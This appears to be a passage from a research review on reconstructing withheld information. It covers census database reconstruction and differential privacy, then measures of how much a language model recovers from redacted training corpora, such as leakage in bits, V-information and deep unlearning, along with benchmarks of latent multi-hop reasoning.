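Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, warned against treating an accurate reconstruction as if it identified people. By the Bureau's figures, the reconstruction matched 91.9% of census records, but an attacker with the commercial list was right in only 41.2% of putative re-identifications, largely because the list was poor. Abowd and colleagues measured reconstruction and re-identification separately, and they point out that commercial data have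 become much more accurate since 2010.

Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer also argued that agencies can prevent reconstruction by using traditional methods properly, and that the size of the areas with exact counts matters more than the choice of method. The contrast between small and large blocks supports their point about size. The Bureau's defenders answer that people need data for small areas, especially to redraw voting districts, and that traditional methods either leave those data exposed or damage them too much. Garfinkel made this case in a 2023 article, writing in its title that the traditional methods "Were Not an Option". Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer stood by their arguments in a rejoinder and said that the article contained misconceptions.

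### The change of method in 2020

In 2018, the Bureau decided to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census because of early reconstruction results. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the published statistics. The 2020 system adds random noise to the counts, searches for a set of records whose totals come close to the noisy counts, and produces the published tables from those records.

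Abowd and colleagues tested this system on the 2010 data, alongside two experimental versions of swapping. The last column gives the attack's precision for the 3.36 million exposed people described above, when the attacker has the census extract.

| Protection | Records matched (age in bands) | Precision for exposed people |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping used in 2010 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 91.1% | 97.4% |
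| Swapping 50% of homes | 62.6% | 77.9% |
| 2020 system | 36.6% | 21.8% |

Swapping 5% of homes protected slightly less well than the method used in 2010 because the experiment did not target small blocks. Even when the researchers swapped half of all homes, the attacker was right about three times in four. Under the 2020 system, the attacker did barely better than the proportional guesser's 20.2%. This is good evidence that the 2020 system protects against the attack they tested, though they acknowledge that someone may find another that works.

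The noise also makes the published data less accurate, especially for small places. Only 8.0% of records matched in blocks with fewer than ten residents, compared with 76.0% in blocks with a thousand or more. Critics object to losing so much accuracy to protect against an attack they consider weak. In the Bureau's defence, Abowd and colleagues cite Christ and colleagues (2022), who found that the new method could be about as accurate as swapping for redistricting, and Wright and Irimata (2021), who judged the 2020 redistricting data fit for use. Those studies concern voting districts, which combine many blocks and so average out much of the noise. They do not establish whether the data are accurate enough for a researcher who needs a reliable count for one village.

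### The 2026 ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned "noise infusion" in the Bureau's data products. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) reports that the order took effect immediately and without public comment. According to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), the Bureau must instead "coarsen" its data, or suppress figures where nothing else will protect privacy. The Census Project's *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026) reports that the Bureau's leaders interpret the ban as covering both swapping and differential privacy. Under that interpretation, the order would rule out the main privacy methods of both the 2010 and the 2020 census.

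Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, describe the change as a step back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau has called insufficient. The Population Association of America's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), issued jointly with other associations, predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both. In August, Bureau officials conceded that they would no longer be able to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

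The 2010 experiment suggests that modest coarsening will not be enough, because the 2010 tables already grouped most adult ages into bands. Suppression has the same weakness as redaction, since the remaining figures may imply the one the agency left out, as they did for the man of 82. Without adding noise, the Bureau's main way to protect people in small places is to publish much less about them.

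### Choosing a baseline

The same attack can look useless or alarming depending on the baseline and the people it covers. In Montana, 87.8% of residents in 2010 were non-Hispanic and gave White as their only race. An attacker who guesses this for every Montanan will usually be right but will learn nothing about any particular person. But one Montanan, on a block of 15 people, reported a combination of four races that nobody else in the state shared. Abowd and colleagues say that an attacker could infer this combination with about 95% confidence, while someone guessing without the person's record would almost never guess it.

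Dick and colleagues compared their attack with several baselines, including guesses based on knowledge of the population from which the private data came. The attack did significantly better, which shows that it had extracted information from the published statistics rather than relying on general knowledge of the population. Similarly, a language model's score of 80% on questions about a withheld subject is little evidence of reconstruction if a well-read guesser would also get 80%.

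## Measuring how much a model has recovered

Each part of a database attack has a rough counterpart in a redacted corpus. The secret bit corresponds to the target fact, such as the identity of the spice in the sauce, and the published total corresponds to a retained passage, such as a review that mentions maple syrup. The model takes the place of the solver and has to find an answer that fits its training data.

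The comparison is imperfect because nobody has a list of the passages that depend on a given fact. A review may reflect the spice, the reviewer's mood or the other food on the plate, so nobody can turn the reviews into exact constraints and prove that only one spice satisfies them.

Facts in text also depend on one another, whereas the secret bits in a database can be independent. A model trained on text about thousands of other sauces may name fenugreek fairly often without any evidence about this one, so the baseline should include those correct answers.

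A language model may also miss a conclusion that its training text implies, so a failed test shows only what one model couldn't do with a certain amount of computing. The information may still be in the corpus for a better model to find.

### The recovered share

The simplest measure compares a model trained on the redacted corpus with one trained on the full corpus:

recovered share = (filtered accuracy − baseline) / (unfiltered accuracy − baseline).

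Suppose a test has four-option questions, so guessing scores 25%. The unfiltered model scores 65% and the filtered model 33%. Subtracting the 25% baseline from both scores gives a recovered share of 8/40, or one fifth. Without the subtraction, the share would be 33/65, or about half.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used this formula at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one with and one without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and gave both the same number of training examples. At one filter setting, accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The unfiltered model was therefore 8.7 points above the 25% baseline and the filtered model 5.8 points above it, so the filtered model kept two thirds of the margin, which they report as a 33% reduction. Small errors in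 accuracy change this share substantially when even the unfiltered model scores only slightly above guessing. Each accuracy here has a margin of 0.4 points, and shifting the two scores by that much in opposite directions moves the share to 59% or 75%.

The baseline matters just as much, as it did for chance matches in the census. A baseline of 25% is right only if the guesser cannot rule out any option. If a well-read person who had never seen the withheld material could score 31% by eliminating implausible answers, the recovered share in the first example would fall from 20% to 6%.

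For the sauce, suppose the question lists ten spices, so guessing is right 10% of the time. If the unfiltered model always answers correctly and the filtered model does so 80% of the time, the recovered share is 70/90, or 78%. This figure would be the same whether the model deduced the spice from the inventory or read it in a food blog that the filter missed.

### Comparing two redacted corpora

A researcher can isolate reconstruction by training two models on different redacted corpora. The first corpus omits only statements of the target fact. The second also omits the supporting evidence, which for the sauce is the inventory, the interview and the reviews. If the first model names fenugreek 80% of the time and the second 10%, the supporting evidence accounts for the 70-point gap. If both score 80%, the answer came from somewhere else, such as a missed copy of the fact or general knowledge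 of cookery.

The researcher has to search both corpora for missed copies of the withheld knowledge. A blog post about methi that survives only in the corpus with the evidence would create a gap between the scores that looks like reconstruction. If it survives in both, it can raise both scores and hide a real effect. The search also has to cover fragments inside unrelated documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives the example of GPT-2, which learned some basic French from stray French sentences in a few of its English training documents.

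The researcher should also replace the deleted documents with neutral text, so that both corpora are the same size, and test both models on other sauces. If the stripped model does worse on those too, the deletions have damaged its general knowledge of cookery, and the gap between the models overstates what the evidence revealed. A result from one fact and one pair of models could be luck, so the comparison needs many target facts and several training runs. Repeated training of a leading model is hardly affordable, so most such experiments will have to use small models.

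*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes the closest published design but reports no experiments. Yang wants to test whether models can make scientific discoveries. A researcher would make a model unlearn the "forget-closure" of a known result: every statement and paraphrase of the result, the intermediate lemmas, and the chains of reasoning that lead back to it. The model would then try to derive the result again from permitted axioms and tools, and a proof checker or hidden tests would judge the attempt. One of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a string of characters in a text.

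This design has only the equivalent of the stripped model, so although success would be evidence of rediscovery from general principles, it wouldn't show how much easier the supporting facts make the task. Because unlearning may leave traces, Yang would also examine the model's internal activations and check whether light fine-tuning brings the result back.

Both designs require the researcher to decide which facts count as supporting facts. A researcher who removed everything that implies a theorem would have to remove its axioms too. The score depends on this decision, and another researcher could reasonably choose differently.

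### Leakage in bits

A gain in percentage points doesn't reflect how hard the fact was to guess. Going from one chance in a million to one in a hundred adds only about one point, but it makes success 10,000 times as likely. Min-entropy leakage measures this ratio on a logarithmic scale:

leakage = log₂ (chance of a correct guess with the evidence / chance without it).

Suppose a withheld fact has 1,024 equally likely candidates, and the retained corpus rules out all but eight. The chance of a correct guess rises from 1/1,024 to 1/8, a factor of 128, or 2⁷, so the corpus has leaked 7 bits. In the sauce example, a rise from 10% to 80% is a factor of eight, or 3 bits. The maximum possible leak about ten equally likely spices is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

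A useful report gives the adversary's final probability as well as the number of bits leaked, because leaks of the same size can leave a fact more or less exposed. Narrowing 1,024 equally likely candidates to eight leaks 7 bits, as does narrowing 128 to one, but the adversary will usually guess wrong in the first case and is certain in the second.

Someone may also want to know something other than the exact fact, such as whether the spice is a legume. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) addresses this with maximal leakage, which measures, in bits, the largest factor by which an adversary could become more likely to guess anything about the secret correctly. If the maximal leakage is 7 bits, no such guess becomes more than 128 times as likely to succeed.

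Early work on leakage used mutual information instead, which is the average reduction in uncertainty. With 1,024 equally likely candidates, the uncertainty starts at 10 bits. Narrowing them to eight leaves 3 bits, so the mutual information is 7 bits, the same as the min-entropy leakage. The two measures separate when a leak is uneven. Compare a corpus that always narrows the candidates to eight with one that identifies the fact 70% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing:

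| | Always narrows to eight | Identifies the fact 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 7 bits | 7 bits |
| Correct first guess | 12.5% | 70% |
| Min-entropy leakage | 7 bits | 9.5 bits |

Issa and colleagues give a more extreme example, due to Smith. In one version, the secret is a random 64-bit number. One program reveals the whole number whenever it is divisible by eight and otherwise reveals almost nothing. Another always reveals the first nine bits. The mutual information is about 8.2 bits for the first program and 9 for the second, so the second seems to leak slightly more. Yet an adversary can guess the number at least one time in eight from the first program's output, and only about once in 36 quadrillion attempts from the second's. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that mutual information is an average, which suits an engineer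 who sends many messages over the same channel, but an adversary may see only one output.

### What Fano's inequality adds

Mutual information is still useful for proving that an adversary must sometimes fail. Fano's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019) survey in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, gives a minimum error rate for any method of guessing. For M equally likely candidates and I bits of mutual information,

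error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M.

With 1,024 candidates and 7 bits recovered, the error rate is at least 1 − 8/10, or 20%, because 3 bits of uncertainty remain. Learning whether the guess was right resolves at most 1 bit. If it was wrong, finding the true answer takes at most 10 more bits, which averages to at most 10 times the error rate over all guesses. So 3 can be at most 1 plus 10 times the error rate, which makes the error rate at least 0.2. Both corpora in the table are above this minimum, with error rates of 87.5% and 30%. A more exact form of the inequality raises the minimum to about 22%.

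The protection disappears if an approximate answer is good enough. Suppose the 1,024 candidates fall into 128 groups of eight, and the adversary only needs the right group. Scarlett and Cevher's version of the inequality for approximate recovery replaces log₂ 1,024 with log₂ 128, which is 7. The lower bound on the error rate becomes 1 − 8/7, which is negative, so the inequality no longer guarantees any errors.

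For the sauce, the inequality gives a minimum number of reviews. To name the right one of ten equally likely spices 90% of the time, a model needs at least 0.9 × 3.32 − 1 ≈ 2 bits. If each review carries 0.05 bits, the model needs at least 40 reviews. Adding up the bits from separate reviews this way is valid as long as the reviews are independent of one another once the spice is fixed.

The inventory and the interview do not meet that condition. A reader learns nothing about the spice from the interview alone, but can work out the answer by combining it with the other documents. A redactor who scored each document separately and added up the scores would badly underestimate this leak.

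### Readers with limited computing power

Fano's inequality applies even to an adversary with unlimited computing power. Real models have much less and may fail to use information that is present. Suppose the inventory survives only as an encrypted file, alongside the label and the interview. Someone with enough computing power could decrypt it, so in Shannon's theory it still identifies the spice, but a model that cannot break the cipher learns nothing from it.

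Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed V-information to capture this difference. V stands for a family of predictors, such as all the models that a researcher could obtain by fine-tuning one network. Let H(Y) be the lowest average surprise that any member of the family can achieve when it predicts Y without the text X, and H(Y|X) the lowest it can achieve with the text. Surprise is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct answer. Then

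V-information from X to Y = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The usable information is zero for a family that cannot decrypt the inventory and about 3.3 bits for one that can, although the text is the same. Xu and colleagues therefore say that computation can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) instead describes processing as making existing information more usable, which is a difference of wording.

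V-information can fall when a stronger model is used. Xu and colleagues prove that a larger model family that contains the smaller one does at least as well both with and without the text, but the difference between its performance with and without the text can shrink. For example, a model that knows a lot about sauces might guess fenugreek before reading any reviews, so the reviews would add little. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) states that the larger family gains at least as much from the text if both families can match the overall frequencies of the answers without it.

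They also show how to estimate the measure. A researcher fine-tunes one model to predict the answer from the text and another to predict it from an empty input, then compares the probabilities they give to correct answers on new examples. For a single case, the difference is

log₂ (probability with the text) − log₂ (probability without it).

If the probability of fenugreek rises from 10% to 80%, the text provides 3 bits of information. The value is negative if misleading reviews push the model towards another spice. Fine-tuning on the secret sauce would teach the model the answer, so the researcher must train on many other recipes with hidden ingredients. This procedure also tests reading, because the text is in the model's input. To measure reconstruction from training data, a researcher could instead apply the same formula to the two models trained on redacted corpora.

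Ethayarajh and colleagues used V-information to find which parts of a text matter, comparing its value before and after isolating one feature. In a dataset for detecting hate speech, 50 potentially offensive words carried most of the information that BERT, an early language model, could use. A redactor could look for supporting facts similarly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures what one source adds for a reader who already has another. By this measure, the interview provides no usable information alone but a great deal to a reader who already has the inventory and the label.

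A newer measure, epiplexity, measures how much structure a model can learn from data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines it using programs that can predict a dataset within a given computing limit. Among these, it selects the program that minimizes the sum of the program's length and the average number of bits needed to encode the data using it. The program's length is the epiplexity, and the remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which looks like randomness to an observer with that much computing power. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve, which plots the model's prediction error during training, and the curve's final level.

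Epiplexity typically grows with computing power, because a stronger model can find patterns that a weaker one can't distinguish from noise. But Finzi and colleagues found an exception when they trained models to predict the result of applying a simple rule many times to a row of cells. Models with little computing power learned an increasingly complicated set of shortcuts. Above a certain computing budget, epiplexity fell abruptly. At that point a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, probably because it had learned the rule itself.

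A more basic problem with using epiplexity to measure recovery is that it counts all learnable structure, whatever the subject. Deleting the inventory would barely change the epiplexity of a large corpus, even if the spice could not be deduced without it. V-information suits the task better because it measures information about a specified answer.

### How much effort an answer takes

A researcher can also count the attempts or reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model writes while working on a problem) that the model needs to reach a correct answer, or measure the computation it uses.

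*Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) describes guessing entropy, the average number of guesses needed to find a secret. With eight equally likely candidates, the average is 4.5. It is about 154 for the corpus that identifies the fact 70% of the time and otherwise leaves all 1,024 candidates, even though the first guess is usually right. Issa and colleagues warn that such averages can make obviously insecure systems look secure. Success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts are more informative. A model that is right in only 2% of independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one correct answer in a hundred. This helps only someone who can check each answer, because anyone else can do little better than pick the most frequent one, which may be wrong.

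Reasoning tokens are easy to count, and a researcher can plot accuracy against the number a model is allowed to use. The count doesn't include reasoning the model does internally, so a model that infers the spice by out-of-context reasoning may need almost no tokens.

The computing needed to reconstruct missing information can grow very quickly with the amount missing. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues applied a simple rule to 32 random bits, hid some of the original bits, and trained a model to predict the output from the rest. The computing required grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, as it would if the model were testing every possible combination. Ten hidden bits have 1,024 possible values, and each further bit doubles the number. The process that generated the data didn't have to infer the hidden bits, because it started with them. Finzi and colleagues compare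 this to a murder mystery, whose author can choose the culprit first, while a reader has to work backwards from the clues. When the data has a more convenient structure, a model may find a method that needs less computing than testing every combination.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford express the effect of redaction as a loss of training efficiency. They measured how well filtered models predicted medical text, then estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. Their largest model trained without individual medical words and word fragments did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. These ratios describe medical text in general, so a model that predicts such text poorly might still recover a particular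 fact. Glarou and Jaggi use a related measure, the number of fine-tuning tokens a model needs to relearn what was withheld.

Any measured effort is an upper limit, because a better prompt or a newer model may reduce it. It also needs its own baseline, which is the effort required without the model. A cook who tries ten equally likely spices one at a time will find the right one after 5.5 tastings on average, so a model whose suggestions take six tastings has saved the cook no work.

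## Deducing a removed fact from facts that imply it

Deleting a fact achieves little if the facts that remain imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, defined this problem precisely and built a test for it. They studied unlearning, which alters a trained model, but their definitions concern sets of facts and so also apply to the facts in a corpus.

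### A child, a father and a marriage

In their example, the target fact is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. It can be deduced from two other facts, that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, using the rule that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. The rule fails when X is Y's stepmother, so the deduction holds only in families without stepmothers.

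Let K be the set of known facts and R the set of rules. To compute the deductive closure, written Ω(K, R), one applies every rule to every combination of facts, adds the conclusions, and repeats until no new fact appears. Suppose a developer removes a set of facts U, which leaves K \ U. Wu and colleagues say that the target fact k is deeply unlearned if

k is not in Ω(K \ U, R).

Removing only the statement about Camila's child fails this condition, because the rule brings it straight back. They call that superficial unlearning.

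A removal set is minimal if it meets the condition but would stop meeting it if the developer restored any one of its facts. In the example, the developer can delete the target and the marriage, or the target and the identity of Wyatt's father. Now suppose the corpus also says that Xavier's wife is Camila. Deleting "Camila's husband is Xavier" no longer helps on its own, because it follows from the statement about his wife. There are still two minimal sets, but they now differ in size:

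- the target and the identity of Wyatt's father
- the target and both statements of the marriage

Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half the facts in their test data. Hiding a single fact could require more than ten deletions.

### Why the best set can be hard to find

A removal set has to include at least one fact from every derivation of the target. If each derivation uses exactly two facts, we can draw each fact as a dot and each derivation as a line between its two facts. The smallest removal set is then the smallest group of dots that touches every line. Finding it is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Checking one proposed set is easy, but forty candidate facts give more than a trillion possible sets.

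Database researchers study the same question as resilience, the smallest number of records that must be deleted to make a query false. In *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility*, Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2015) proved that, for queries that combine several tables and use each only once, finding the smallest deletion is NP-complete if the query contains a structure they call a triad and takes polynomial time otherwise. *Resilience for Regular Path Queries* (2024) considers facts that form paths through a network, where the problem is again NP-hard for some simple queries and manageable for others. These results concern the worst case, so a developer with a few dozen facts about one family may find the smallest deletion without difficulty.

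The smallest deletion may also be the wrong choice. In an example from Freire and colleagues, deleting one record removes both an unwanted result and a harmless one, while deleting two other records removes only the unwanted result. They also allow for records that nobody may delete. In a training corpus, these might be the facts of school chemistry, which a developer would be unlikely to remove just to hide one recipe.

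Wu and colleagues used an approximate method. Their algorithm goes through the derivations of the target and deletes a randomly chosen fact from each one that is still intact. It then does the same for the derivations of every fact it has deleted, since the rules could otherwise restore them. Finally, it tries putting each fact back and leaves it in place if the target still cannot be deduced. Running the algorithm many times gives varied minimal sets, which may not include the best one.

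### The family benchmark

Wu and colleagues found real databases too incomplete for a fair test. One listed a country as another's neighbour, but not the reverse. They therefore invented 100 people across four generations, with 400 facts about family relationships and 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. Forty-eight rules connected the family relationships. The researchers trained four language models to memorize all 700 facts, then used four unlearning methods to remove 55 target facts, one at a time.

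Each attempt received two scores. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of all the facts outside that set that the model still knew. No method reached 0.8 on both measures on any model. The best result came from gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that the target becomes less probable. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, its accuracy was 0.77 when recall was at least 0.8. Hiding one fact this way made the model lose about 160 others. When the model had to forget only the target itself, the same method could do so with little other damage.

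Even a recall of 0.8 is a lenient standard, because someone can still deduce the target from the remaining facts whenever recall is below 1. Any set of deletions that blocks the target must contain a complete minimal set. For example, suppose a method removes the target and "Camila's husband is Xavier" but leaves the statement about Xavier's wife. It has removed two of the three facts in the larger minimal set, a recall of two thirds, but Wyatt's parentage still follows.

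The benchmark also doesn't account for surnames. Almost everyone in it has their father's surname, but the 48 rules cover only family relationships. If a developer deletes the name of Wyatt's father but keeps Camila's marriage to Xavier Ross, the deleted fact counts as deeply unlearned, even though a reader who sees that Wyatt is also a Ross could still make a good guess that Xavier is his father.

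The models in this test are now old and small. Wu and colleagues found that the better methods did less damage in the larger models, and suggested that the larger ones represent the connections between facts better.

### Searching for support and cutting it

Fixed rules suit an invented family better than most real subjects. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe a model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains two related facts: the mountain has a crater at its summit, and volcanic activity forms craters. These facts make it likely, but not certain, that Mount Fuji is a volcano, because meteorites form craters too. Wei and colleagues question an unlearned model about facts near the target and collect those it affirms with enough confidence. A stronger language model then judges how well these facts support the target. They found that ordinary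 tests, which ask only about the target, overestimate how much a model has forgotten. Related facts could reveal the target even when the model's confidence in them was low.

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) went on to remove the supporting facts. Their examples come from the Harry Potter novels. A model can recover the target fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from the facts that Arthur Weasley is Ron's father and that he is Ginny's father.

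The method first asks the model for facts about Ron and records every name in the answer. It also uses the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the network's middle layers into words, to find names that the model represents internally but did not mention. It then asks the model how each name is related to Ron, and continues from the new names until it reaches Ginny or the path becomes too long. A language model checks whether the facts on each path, without any others, support the target. The method drops paths that fail this check and facts that the original model did not reliably recall.

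The last step is to choose a cut, a set of supporting facts whose removal breaks every path that the search found. Each fact has a price, which is the model's confidence in it, and the method looks for the cheapest cut. Suppose there are two paths, one through each parent:

| Supporting fact | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.95 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.80 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.90 |
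| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.70 |

The cut with the lowest total weight removes the two facts about Ginny, so the model can keep the facts about Ron's parents. Its total weight is 1.50, compared with 1.85 for removing the two facts about Ron.

Fast algorithms can find a minimum cut even in a large network. The method avoids the NP-hard version of the problem by treating all support as chains of facts between two names. Some deductions don't form such chains, such as the one that identified the secret spice by eliminating nine other ingredients. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) similarly criticizes recent tests of unlearning for focusing mainly on chains, and offers a benchmark with more varied reasoning.

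### What the cut saves and what it misses

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 target facts for each of two models. Their forgetting score is the average damage to the supporting paths. A path scores 1 if the model now gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, its score is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact. To measure side effects, they asked the model about 30 nearby facts for each target and counted how often its answer stayed the same.

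These are the results for Gemma4-31B with an unlearning method that makes unwanted statements less probable while continuing to train the model on facts it should keep:

| What the method removed | Facts removed | Forgetting score | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and all support found | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

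Removing all the support broke nearly every path but ruined most of the model's knowledge of the surrounding story. The cut avoided most of that damage but achieved only about a third of the possible gain in forgetting. The same unlearning method did much better on the other model, Qwen3.5-27B, where the cut raised the forgetting score from 0.555 to 0.883 and left 89.1% of nearby answers unchanged. Removing all the support raised the score to 0.947.

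A high forgetting score can also be a sign of a broken model, because wrong answers count as forgetting. When Wang and colleagues used plain gradient ascent to remove all the support from Gemma, the model got a perfect forgetting score of 1.000, but it also scored zero on nearby facts and on a general test of reasoning.

The cut can only break paths that the search finds. The search found at least one valid path for 93% of the targets on Gemma and 96% on Qwen, but it may have missed other paths to the same targets. On Gemma it found 1,376 valid paths in total, while a search of a reference list of facts from the novels found 2,794. The figures were closer on Qwen, at 2,618 and 3,197, which may help explain why the cut worked better on Qwen.

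Hiding more facts at once was harder. On Qwen, the average forgetting score across five unlearning methods was 0.991 for 50 targets, 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. Wang and colleagues suspect that the search missed more of the support for the additional targets, which had fewer known paths. A developer withholding a whole subject would have to hide far more than 200 facts.

### From altered models to edited corpora

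All these studies change the weights of a trained model, so some of the damage they report comes from the unlearning methods. In the family benchmark, gradient ascent harmed other family relationships more than birthplaces and jobs, probably because those relationships are more similar to the target. Deleting a sentence before training does not directly damage what the model learns from other sentences. The figures of 0.196 and 0.844 are therefore weak evidence of how much would be lost by redacting a corpus.

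Each fact in Wu's benchmark is a single entry that a developer can redact by itself, but a fact on the internet may appear in thousands of documents, and deleting whole documents also removes the other facts they contain. The developer also has to find every copy of each supporting fact, because one missed copy can let the model deduce the removed fact again.

The logic of deduction carries over to data filtering. If the remaining text implies the target fact, a developer has to remove enough of that text to break every derivation, including those nobody has noticed. There are often several sets of passages that could be removed, and the developer should compare what would be lost with each. The search is harder to transfer because it requires querying a model already trained on the withheld subject. A developer could run it on an older model trained on unfiltered text, then use the results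 to redact the corpus for the next model.

Neither benchmark shows that an altered model would make these deductions itself. Wu and colleagues imagine an adversary who extracts the supporting facts from the model and does the reasoning, while Wang and colleagues test the facts on each path separately. If models could not combine facts learned from different documents, a redacted corpus would be safer against users who ask only for the final answer.

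### Joining two facts silently

Researchers test this kind of deduction with two-hop questions, which require a model to combine two facts that share a middle term. For example, a model might learn that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in a town called Showing. To say where Russ's spouse was born, it has to get from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing. In the strictest version of the test, the model must answer without writing out any reasoning first.

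Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models on invented facts like these, so none could have seen the answers before. The training data included examples of correct two-hop answers about other people. All four models learned the individual facts. They answered new two-hop questions well when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they couldn't.

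One possible explanation is that a model, which processes text through a series of layers, stores the facts in the wrong order. If Hay's birthplace is in an early layer and Russ's marriage is in a later one, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time, which would give roughly 50% accuracy. Balesni and colleagues also forced the models to store the facts in the right order, and accuracy did not improve. They suspect instead that a model learns "Hay" separately as an answer and as the subject of a question, and has trouble using one in place of the other.

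Models could still join two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also join an invented fact to one learned in pretraining. For instance, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, a model could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. Accuracy on such questions was about 20%. Without guessing, it could not have been much higher than 65%, because the models knew the real-world fact only about 65% of the time.

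Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, came closer to the conditions of redaction by training small models from scratch. Their corpus described 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some people, the corpus also included text that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. For the others, it gave each fact only separately. In a typical run, a model answered 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, about people whose facts had appeared only separately. Accuracy on two-hop questions reached 76% for people who had appeared in combined text. Karmim and colleagues concluded that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

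The middle term may be the one that most needs to appear in combined training examples. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that standard models answered almost no two-hop questions when the middle term had never appeared in a two-hop training example. This would fit the results about programming languages, because plenty of text on the internet about other subjects mentions Scala in passing. It would also mean that silent deduction is more likely for well-known subjects than for obscure ones.

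### Larger models

Relying on this weakness would be risky because the models that Karmim and colleagues trained had at most 774 million parameters, and the ability to deduce facts seems to appear only in larger models trained on more text. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), most models stayed near random guessing on a simple two-hop test. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, reached about 50%.

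Leading models are much larger and also harder to test, because a model may have seen the question's subject and answer together in one document. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions where this might have happened. The best models succeeded about 80% of the time when the middle term was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year.

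In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) used unusual combinations of real facts, such as the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. Always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

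All the models were at or near chance on four hops. The scores for the two newer models come from prompts that also contained the numbers from 1 to 300. The numbers are irrelevant to the question but give the model more text to process before it answers, and adding them raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%. The Gemini results are less certain than the others because Greenblatt could not switch off that model's written reasoning and had to mark any answer that included it as wrong.

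In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) reports that by September 2026 the model could manage roughly four or five hops. One question asked it to take the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was right in all 20 attempts, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time. When the question instead described Belgrade as a capital on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20%. This was an informal test of 24 prompts, most of them about fairly well-known facts. Even so, given these results, the failures of small models are a poor guide to what a current model can deduce silently.

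### Why written reasoning matters

A model that can write out its reasoning doesn't need to combine the facts in one step. Once it writes that Russ's spouse is Hay, the name is in its context, and it only needs to recall Hay's birthplace. This is why the models that Balesni and colleagues tested could do well with written steps and fail completely without them. A user who wants the withheld fact has no reason to forbid those steps, and can also ask the two questions separately and combine the answers.

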